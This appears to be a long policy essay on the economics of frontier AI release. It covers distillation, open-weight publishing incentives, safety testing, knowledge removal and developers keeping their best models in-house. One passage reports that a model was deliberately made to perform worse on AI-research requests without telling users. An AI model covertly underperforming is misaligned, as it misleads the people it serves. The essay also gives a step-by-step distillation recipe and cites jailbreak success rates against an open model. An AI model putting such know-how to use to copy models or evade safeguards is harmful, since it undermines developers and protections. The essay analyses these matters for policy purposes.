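The meaning of this result is unclear. In theory, long-term interest rates rise if people expect either great abundance or human extinction, because saving for the distant future then matters less. But yields might also rise because companies borrow to build their own computing around open-weight models. Björkegren cautions that the sample is small, and the estimates measure the effect of the releases only if the release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves bond markets. Share prices would be more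 direct evidence about closed developers' profits. US technology firms closely tied to AI may have had lower returns around open-weight releases, but the estimates are too noisy to be confident.

### How distillation works

Rivals can catch up without the leader's help by buying chips, hiring researchers and having the same ideas. If the leader sells access to its model, rivals can also copy it through distillation. The model being copied is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. A company distilling a model through an ordinary paid account would follow roughly these steps.

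1. It writes a large set of questions and tasks covering the skills it wants, such as debugging programs or answering legal questions. Software can produce most of them by varying a few thousand examples.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the API and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers. For programming it can run the code, and for mathematics it can check the result, so only correct work remains.
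4. It trains the student to produce the saved answers. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is zero if the student would have written exactly the same answer with certainty.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak spots, and writes more questions about those.

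The teacher model can also grade answers. The student model writes several answers to a question, the teacher picks the best, and the student trains on that answer. This needs far less text from the teacher, since picking an answer takes fewer words than writing one.

Buying a leading model's answers to train a rival model costs little by the standards of AI development. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a million questions of 500 tokens each would cost $4,000, and answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions. The rival would still have to pay for training its own model and for the people who design the questions.

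When a student model is trained on another model's answers, skills transfer well if the answers show how to do the task. A worked proof contains the steps as well as the result, and a record of an AI agent fixing a program shows which file it opened first and what it did when a test failed. Tone and layout transfer most easily, which can make the student model look better than it is.

Other things transfer badly. The student learns only about what the questions cover, so it misses facts that never come up in the teacher's answers. It also copies the teacher's mistakes, and if it is too small or too poorly trained to follow the teacher's reasoning, it may learn to write convincing answers that are wrong. The rival also doesn't get the leader's training methods, chips or next model. Distillation therefore helps most when the rival already has a strong model. It can shorten a lag of several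 months, but it doesn't give a weak company a leading model.

### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. The administration claimed that Fable's outputs had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build the model, but Nvidia's boss disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Researchers objected that the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some credited K3 to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

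The dates limit how Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as it is accused of doing. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June before the US export order took it offline, and access began to return on 1 July. Moonshot was already promoting Kimi K3 in Shanghai on 17 July, so an ordinary customer would have had less than three weeks in total to collect Fable's answers. The first stage of training a large model takes weeks or months, so Fable's answers could hardly have affected that stage. Moonshot might have used them in the final stage, which is shorter and where distillation is most useful. It could also have continued training after it first showed the model, and might have used older American models for longer.

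Kimi K3's scores don't show whether distillation helped it. Raschka's lag of 95 days means that, if the weights came out at the end of July as planned, K3 matched a closed model from late April, before Fable 5 was available. But a distilled model is usually weaker than the model it learned from, so the scores are consistent with a little distillation or none.

Better evidence would come from Anthropic's records. If a group of accounts with shared payment details had sent millions of similar questions, and K3's answers later closely matched Claude's on those questions but not on comparable ones, that would be strong evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's answers. A similar style would be much weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and any company that trains on web pages will pick some of it up.

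### What the defences cost honest customers

A developer can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning. Many recent models write long working notes before they answer, and these notes are the most useful part of the output for training another model. When OpenAI launched its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the notes and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But a programmer who can't read the notes has more trouble working out why an answer went wrong, and an outside researcher has less evidence for checking whether the model's reasoning was deceptive. Hiding the notes also doesn't stop a rival from using the model to grade its own model's answers.

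Account checks can exclude known competitors and customers in certain countries, and usage limits can slow everyone else. But a determined rival can open many accounts or buy access through a reseller. The checks are a greater burden for a two-person start-up or a university in a restricted country, which may have to submit identity documents and wait for approval.

A developer can also look for suspicious patterns and block the requests, but very few customers are distilling. Suppose 100 accounts in a million are doing it, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would catch 90 distillers and flag about 10,000 honest customers, or 111 for each distiller. Some of the developer's best customers might well be flagged, since a company that tests the model on thousands of varied questions before signing a contract looks a lot like a distiller.

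These defences can be useful without being perfect, because a rival that needs longer to collect its data takes longer to catch up. But making the data more expensive won't achieve much, because even at ten times the price, the million answers would cost only about $2 million. Defences need to slow the rival down or reduce the quality of the data it collects, and reducing the quality usually makes the product worse for everyone.

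### Whether others will release it anyway

The most common argument against withholding a model is that someone else will soon offer the same thing. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up with closed models, so it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities in safe hands. At the time, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were warning organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

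The marginal-risk test can also be applied to a rival model that may not exist yet. If the lag is five months, a developer that withholds its model for a year gives up a year's sales for five months of protection. The rival's model is also likely to be more dangerous than the one withheld, because the rival may take less care. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks testers set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same tricks failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder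 its tests of open-weight models.

Uren was right that open-weight models would catch up, but expected it too soon. In June 2026, the best open-weight model that AISI tested was roughly level with closed models from the previous November to February. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was well ahead of those. GLM-5.3 came close to it in August, and an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 only in November. A developer that released its model in June because withholding it seemed pointless would have given attackers the tool several months before they could otherwise get it.

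The argument also covers only the abilities that rivals already have. GLM-5.3 makes it hard to justify withholding a model that is no better, but it doesn't settle whether to sell the next one, which may be half a year ahead. A developer could justify selling every new model on the grounds that others will catch up eventually, and so could its competitors. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. If each sells a dangerous model because it expects the other three to, they make each other's predictions come true. If all four held back, the ability would still become available when open-weight models caught up, but months later.

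The value of those months depends on whether anybody can use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Suppose defenders repair the flaws a model can find at a steady rate, so that half of those remaining disappear every h months, and attackers get an equally good model L months after the defenders do. Compared with giving it to both at once, the head start prevents a share

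1 − 2^(−L/h)

of the harm those flaws would have caused.

| Time to repair half the flaws | Harm prevented by a 3-month head start | Harm prevented by a 6-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 65% | 88% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% |

The first row might fit a web browser that updates itself, and the last row a factory that rarely replaces its control systems. A short lead mainly helps people who can act quickly. For biological weapons, there may be nothing to patch, and a new vaccine or better monitoring could take years, so a few months of delay would mostly postpone the danger.

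Fixing software can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could let an attacker read the files on a victim's computer. A head start therefore protects people only once the fixes reach their machines. Defenders who find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes slowly could leave users worse off when an open-weight model arrives.

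Withholding a model may also lengthen the developer's lead. If rivals learn from the model's answers, they can't start until the developer sells access, so the developer partly controls when "others will release it anyway." This kind of delay costs the developer less than waiting while rivals catch up on a fixed schedule, because its profit starts to decline only at launch. It also does more for safety. On the other hand, selling access can help the developer stay ahead. Interconnects suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training their models directly on user feedback, which they can't collect from a model that has no users.

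Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Fable's safeguards could explain part of this difference, because they make its hacking skills much harder to distil than its general skills. But open-weight models were already six to ten months behind in hacking and about three months behind in general ability in 2025, before Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model with these safeguards. Something else must explain a good part of the difference, perhaps that training a model to carry out long attacks is harder.

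A fairer test would compare models of similar ability that developers sold immediately, offered only to vetted users, or kept secret for a while, and measure how long rivals took to match each one from the day it was finished. If rivals took just as long to match the secret models, distillation would matter little and the argument that others will release anyway would be much stronger. Developers could also measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of an open-weight model with the same computing power and giving only one of them a million answers from a closed model. To judge how much a head start helps defenders, researchers could count how many of the flaws found by early users have been repaired on ordinary people's computers by the day an equally capable open-weight model appears, and check whether attacks on the remaining flaws then increase. The UK's National Cyber Security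 Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so these figures could be available within a year or so if software companies keep track of them.

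## Why some developers publish their weights and others stop

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months because a few companies spend heavily on training models and then let anyone download them. They do this mainly for commercial reasons, and other companies have stopped releasing weights because those reasons no longer applied.

### Making money from a free model

A company that publishes a model's weights loses some sales to other hosts, but it can accept this if the free model brings in more money elsewhere. For example, Özcan and colleagues mention that a company can make AI cheap so that customers buy more of something else it sells.

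Amazon rents out computing power and designs its own AI chips. On 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo and launched a new chip system with it (Fried, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, 2026). Customers can run Ergo on their own hardware, but Amazon optimised it for Amazon chips (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). A "Turbo" version on its newest chips generates 2,200 tokens a second, more than five times the speed of Amazon's standard service (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). Customers who start with the free weights therefore have a good reason to rent Amazon's machines later. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the document and reply that cost 16 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 1.6 cents with Ergo.

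A company with no cloud business can release its weights for free to win users from the market leader. Few businesses would leave Claude for a slightly weaker model at the same price, but some would if they could modify the model and run it wherever they like. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). People who have built a product on one of these model families would have to redo some of that work to switch.

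Some customers want control more than a low price. Mistral, a Paris company, sells what it calls sovereign AI, meaning models that a government or business can run on its own machines under its own rules. It also argues that security teams can't depend on closed models, because the provider's safeguards may block legitimate defensive work (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The US export order of June 2026 helped Mistral's pitch by cutting off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Mythos overnight, which could not have happened with a model on the agency's own servers.

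### What publishing costs the developer

Suppose a company would make a profit of M dollars a month by selling access with the weights kept private, and would lose a share x of it to other hosts after publishing them. Publishing brings in G dollars of extra profit elsewhere, and costs K dollars in expected lawsuits and other consequences of misuse. Publishing pays if

G > xM + K

A hypothetical company whose model trails the leaders could make only $20 million a month from selling access. If it would lose 60% of that by publishing the weights, publishing costs it $12 million plus, say, $3 million for K. It should publish if it expects G, the gain from cloud customers and new users, to be $30 million. If its next model takes the lead and could earn $500 million a month, publishing would cost over $300 million, and G would have to grow tenfold to make up for it.

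Developers can reduce x with a licence. Moonshot attached restrictive terms to Kimi K3's weights, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported in July 2026, and the limited commercial terms of Meta's latest licence let many but not all developers use the model for free. Licences do little to stop attackers, but they work better on rivals, because a large hosting company has a legal department and assets it could lose in a lawsuit. Amazon's licence is more generous and permits free commercial use and redistribution by anyone who follows its acceptable-use policy, according to Paul (2026) in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*.

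A developer can also sell access to a model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the margin on a model halves every six months, those 12 days bring in less than 5% of what it would ever earn if it stayed closed, so Moonshot must expect to benefit mostly after publication.

K is harder to estimate. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that several US states were trying to expand developers' liability for what other people do with their models. A closed developer can show a court its filters and the accounts it banned, but a developer can't control copies of weights it has published. The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to publish weaker models, since it exempts open-source ones from some documentation. The exemption ends once a model poses a systemic risk, as Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.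 Both kinds of law give developers less reason to publish as their models become more capable.

### Six developers compared

| Developer | Decision | Reason given | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, but keeps Muse Wonder closed | Security and performance | Advertising, with a newer business in AI services |
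| OpenAI | Published gpt-oss in August 2025, but keeps its flagship models closed | gpt-oss was behind the frontier | Selling access |
| Alibaba | Published many Qwen models, but withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 | Unclear | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Published Ergo on 1 December 2026 | Customers want control | Online shopping, cloud computing and chips |
| Mistral | Published Large 4 on 29 October 2026 | Sovereign AI, and help for defenders | Selling models and services to businesses and governments |
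| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 4 November | Help for defenders, and a gradual spread of abilities | Selling access and subscriptions |

Meta has changed course the most. It once described open-source AI as a way to control its own destiny, and published its strongest Llama models. By August 2025 it had delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep future models closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has since said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In October 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two desktop computers. This was an existing model, Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*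 (2026) shows, and Meta did not publish the newer Muse Wonder.

Safety is probably only part of the explanation. Meta began to turn away from openness when its models were relatively weak, after Llama 4 had disappointed people who expected it to match the best closed models. Meta also now runs its own API, so it has more to lose by publishing its weights. And Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with withholding Muse Wonder.

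OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, then published it two days before launching GPT-5. AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI approved the publication partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models. The timing also protected OpenAI's sales, because anyone who wanted its best model still had to pay for GPT-5.

Alibaba, like Amazon, runs a large cloud and could profit from a free model in the same way, but it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max. One possible reason is that Qwen4-Max was more competitive than Amazon's Ergo. Alibaba claimed that its model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), while Ergo was about six months behind the leaders. On a programming test that Amazon keeps secret so that nobody can train on it, Ergo solved 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Amazon,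 *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Alibaba may also have less need to publish now that so many developers already use Qwen. Politics may be another reason, since Özcan and colleagues wondered in 2025 whether the Chinese government would keep allowing companies to publish their strongest models.

Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, while leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. It is unlikely to be able to charge as much as Anthropic, but it can offer European governments open weights, which Anthropic doesn't. Moonshot faces close competition in China. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that Z.ai and DeepSeek gained on Moonshot after Kimi K3's success in July. Customers who want an open-weight model can easily switch between the three companies.

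### Whether capability pushes developers to publish

The pressure on a developer to publish its weights seems to depend on how its model compares with its competitors' models, because customers pay a lot for the best model and much less for one that is six months old. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. The three companies that published flagship models in late 2026 were all behind the closed leaders. These cases don't support the idea that the pressure grows as a developer's models improve.

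So far, no developer has withheld its weights because of its model's absolute capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable than gpt-oss, and Moonshot published it because closed models had moved further ahead. Progress by the leading developers may even push followers to publish, since it reduces what followers can charge for access. A closed developer that isn't tempted to publish its own weights can therefore still increase the number of strong open-weight models by improving its own.

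Six companies are a small sample, and their motives are mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a partial exception, because Moonshot published a model that led on at least one test. In Amazon's tests, it had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on the public programming benchmark DeepSWE, at 77.9% against 75.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. It was well behind on scientific work, with 35.7% against 70.2%, and on Amazon's secret programming test. The evidence would be clearer if Moonshot or DeepSeek took the lead overall and had to choose between giving the model away and charging what Anthropic charges.

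### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 alarmed people in Washington, and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies, investors and other organisations published an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that start-ups, universities and hospitals could build on open weights without training a model from scratch. They also said that more competition would lower prices and that customers would not be locked in to one provider. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer can't control the copies. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many researchers examining a model will find flaws that one company would miss. They asked the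 government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and testing tools, and urged it to avoid premature restrictions.

Most of the signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, Dell sells the servers, Microsoft rents out the data centres and Hugging Face hosts the files. Perplexity and Replit build products on AI models, so lower prices reduce their costs. Mistral, Meta and the American start-up Reflection publish weights themselves. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity and could use open models in its products. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have promoted open software for decades and have less obvious financial reasons to sign. Google and OpenAI first stayed out but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic didn't sign,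 and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business.

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. In his view, publishing weights has little effect on that risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as intended, and thinks open weights may increase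 those risks.

Amodei proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against large-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The chip and distillation measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state, so they serve the company's interests whatever their merits. Anthropic would have to pass the tests too, though a developer that keeps its weights private could cite its safeguards to argue that a risky model is safe enough.

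Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, and both sides want targeted laws against unlawful distillation. But the signatories think wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went as well as it did with the Covid vaccines.

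Software gives the signatories a better case, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. But not all defenders are equally able to do this. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes. K3 got an average of 17 steps into a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for leading American models. The agencies concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it a way in, as quoted in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A bank can use K3 to check its own code, but a dentist's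 office, which is the kind of target K3 could break into, probably won't.

On the other hand, restricted release leaves most defenders without access to the model. Anthropic chose about 40 organisations for Mythos Preview, and a hospital in Portugal or a volunteer who maintains old software was unlikely to be among them. Both could use open weights if they had the time and skill.

Rigorous testing before release can settle only some of these questions, though Amodei wrote that it should settle them. Testers can measure how often a model writes a working attack, but not how fast thousands of organisations will install patches, which also affects whether attackers or defenders gain more. Open models could be a net help in software that updates itself and a net harm in biology, in which case both sides would be right about different dangers.

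### Publishing only behind the frontier

OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss suggests a compromise in which developers publish only models weaker than the best closed ones. Moonshot has adopted a version of this rule for hacking ability. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months.

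The rule is appealing because it limits marginal risk, since someone else already offers the ability. But a published model has no lasting safeguards, unlike a closed one. The limit also rises whenever a closed developer launches a stronger model, so the rule delays the publication of dangerous abilities but never prevents it. It also gives the most permissive closed developer a lot of influence, because its launch determines when everyone else can publish.

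AI Frontiers objects that the rule would keep everyone else dependent on a few companies for the best AI, which it calls digital feudalism. It argues for openness by default, with restrictions only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage is harder to defend after AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro than it was in August 2025.

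### Testing first, and publishing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose using safety tests to decide how openly a model is released. Most models could still be free to download. For a risky model with scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers it had vetted, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without getting the weights.

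With vetted downloads, one leak gives the whole model to everyone, a weakness that medical data shares only in part. If 200 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking the files in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 laboratories, it would be 18%. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights never leave the developer's control.

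Developers can also offer a model through an API for a while before they publish it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because it lets the developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Mistral opened Large 4 to outside users on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later, after tests with developers, security experts and governments. But it kept training the model throughout. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on a test of programming agents rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks. The early testers therefore tried a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. A serious testing period would avoid this by starting after training ends.

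Testing also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Government testers had Kimi K3 for less than two weeks before its weights were due to be released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that they found its safeguards didn't block requests to develop attacks. Moonshot published it anyway. Amodei's proposal would make the tests mandatory, but he accepts that they would have to be global and include China. China showed some sign of interest in October 2026, when it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws.

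### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could instead publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and, unusually, reported how well it worked. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

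Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
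|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But before the removal, the model had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. General programming skill seems to account for most of the remaining gain. The published version still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so Moonshot followed its own rule and gave everyone an ability that Anthropic restricts to vetted users.

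The removal may also have come too late. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which had already finished its first stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Someone with the weights could also restore the missing material by fine-tuning. Moonshot could test this by measuring how much extra training it takes to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%. If a few thousand dollars of training is enough, the removal protects people only from attackers who are unwilling to make that effort.

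Mistral took the opposite approach and trained Large 4 to be better at security work while teaching it to refuse malicious requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of them, the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused about 94% in the same comparison, yet government testers found that it helped them develop attacks without resistance. A high refusal rate on standard questions is therefore a poor guide to how much help a determined attacker would get, even before fine-tuning the refusals away.

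Removing knowledge has worked better in biology. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another attempt, with gpt-oss, didn't work, so success depends on the details of the method. A developer can leave out much of virology and lose few customers. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, which is these companies' main product, and Moonshot removed only the part it could do without.

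## Using the best model inside the company instead of selling it

A developer that neither sells access to a model nor publishes its weights can still make money by using the model internally. The model can speed up the company's research, help it build products that competitors can't match, or discover products to sell in other industries, such as new drugs. If this income is large enough, the developer has a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself, and the pressure to sell access could weaken as models improve.

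### What a developer gains by being the only user

A company can use a model internally while also selling access to it. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 while vetted customers pay for access to it. So a company that keeps a model to itself gains only what it earns from being the sole user, plus the value of the chips that customers would have used.

Suppose a model speeds up its developer's research by a fraction a, and would speed up rivals' research by a fraction b if they could buy access. Over D months, the model adds aD months of progress at the ordinary pace to the developer's lead if the developer keeps it, and (a − b)D months if it sells access. Selling access therefore leaves the lead bD months shorter than keeping the model would, regardless of how much the model speeds up the developer's own research.

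Suppose, as an invented example, that a model earns $1 billion in its first month and its margin halves every six months. A developer that withholds it for six months loses $4.3 billion. If selling the model would make rivals' research 20% faster, withholding it for those six months adds 1.2 months to the developer's lead. Each extra month of lead might be worth about $1 billion, because the next model would keep its full price for a month longer. The added lead would then be worth $1.2 billion, much less than the lost sales. To make up for those sales, the model would have to make rivals 72% faster, or 36% faster if the next model would earn twice as much. As models get better at AI research, this speedup grows, and at some point a purely commercial developer would prefer not to sell.

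The company can also make money from products built with the model, but the risk depends on whether the product itself runs the model. If the company sells accounting software that the model wrote, customers never get access to the model. But if the product runs the model whenever someone uses it, the company has released the model to the public in a narrower form. A rival could distil some of its ability and a criminal could try to misuse it, though a rival could copy much less from a tool that only checks contracts than from an open-ended chat window.

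Drug discovery takes years to pay off. A molecule with a 10% chance of becoming a drug worth $5 billion in ten years is worth about $190 million today at a 10% annual interest rate, before subtracting the cost of clinical trials. The company's model would need to find more than 20 such molecules to make up for the $4.3 billion, counting only those that customers would otherwise have found first. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that language models had not yet shortened biotechnology development much, because physical work was the bottleneck, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

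### A long lead, a narrow lead and a tie

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer's best choice depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several companies are tied, competition drives down the price of access, and they should sell products built on their models instead. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older models. The newsletter says OpenAI and Anthropic have this kind of narrow lead, because Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese open-weight developers are close behind them.

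A developer with a long lead is usually better off selling access to its model than using it to compete with its customers. With no close rival, it can charge banks, hospitals and software companies much of what the model is worth to them, without having to learn their businesses. Economists make the same argument about other monopoly suppliers, which can often collect their profit through the price they charge, without taking over their customers' businesses. The argument fails if selling access shortens the lead, either because rivals distill the model or because they use it to speed up their research.

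If competitors have equally good models, a company gains nothing by keeping its own model to itself, because they can build the same products with theirs. Competitors can also copy each other's products quickly, so the profit may go to companies that already have loyal customers or cheap computing, regardless of how good their models are.

The argument for hoarding is weaker when the lead is narrow. The leading closed developers were weeks apart in late 2026. If a company is two months ahead and needs six weeks to build a product, it has about two weeks left before others can build the same thing. That could be enough for payroll software, which businesses rarely replace once they have moved their records into it, but it is unlikely to be enough for a programming assistant, which users can replace in an afternoon.

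A leading company that keeps its best model for internal use also helps the company in second place. If OpenAI withheld its best model and Anthropic kept selling, Anthropic would gain customers and could spend the revenue on catching up. The strategy works better if both companies withhold their best models, but neither can count on the other to do so.

A cheaper option is to keep the best model in-house and continue selling the second best. If the second-best model is as good as anything rivals offer, most customers will stay, and the developer loses only the extra they would have paid for the newest one. That amount may be modest. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (Lü 吕, 2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in August, when it was the most advanced one on general sale. Fable had been back on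 the market for only about six weeks, so its share may have grown later.

### What hoarding would cost

Big Technology accepts that keeping its best model in-house would probably destroy a developer's API revenue. Anthropic could survive this for a while. The cash, investments and available credit it had at the end of September would cover its computing commitments for about 25 months with no sales, not counting salaries. New products or drugs developed with the model would have to start making money within two years, and investors would have to stay patient while revenue collapsed.

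Computing power also limits hoarding. A company that tries to enter software, drug discovery and finance at once has to divide its chips and best engineers among them while still training its next model. Customers pay for the chips they use and find their own uses for the model. Ending sales would also free relatively few chips. Anthropic spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers, so moving every serving chip to research would fall far short of doubling its research computing.

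Customers may also stop trusting a supplier that keeps the best abilities for itself. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model perform worse on requests related to building advanced AI, without showing users when this happened. *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the limit so that the model either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, with a notice to the user in both cases.

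Those customers were angry mainly about the secrecy. A disclosed limit of this kind partly substitutes for hoarding, because it denies rivals some help with research while the developer keeps its other sales. But a software company whose AI supplier also builds software has reason to worry about what the supplier will withhold next. It can protect itself by moving some work to another provider or to an open-weight model.

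Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected keeping the best models for the company's own use. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he told an interviewer, adding that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." This position also suits OpenAI's business, which sells access to its models. It doesn't rule out delays, and in August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. A better test of Altman's position would be a model that was safe to sell but worth more to OpenAI if nobody else had it.

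### Model 2

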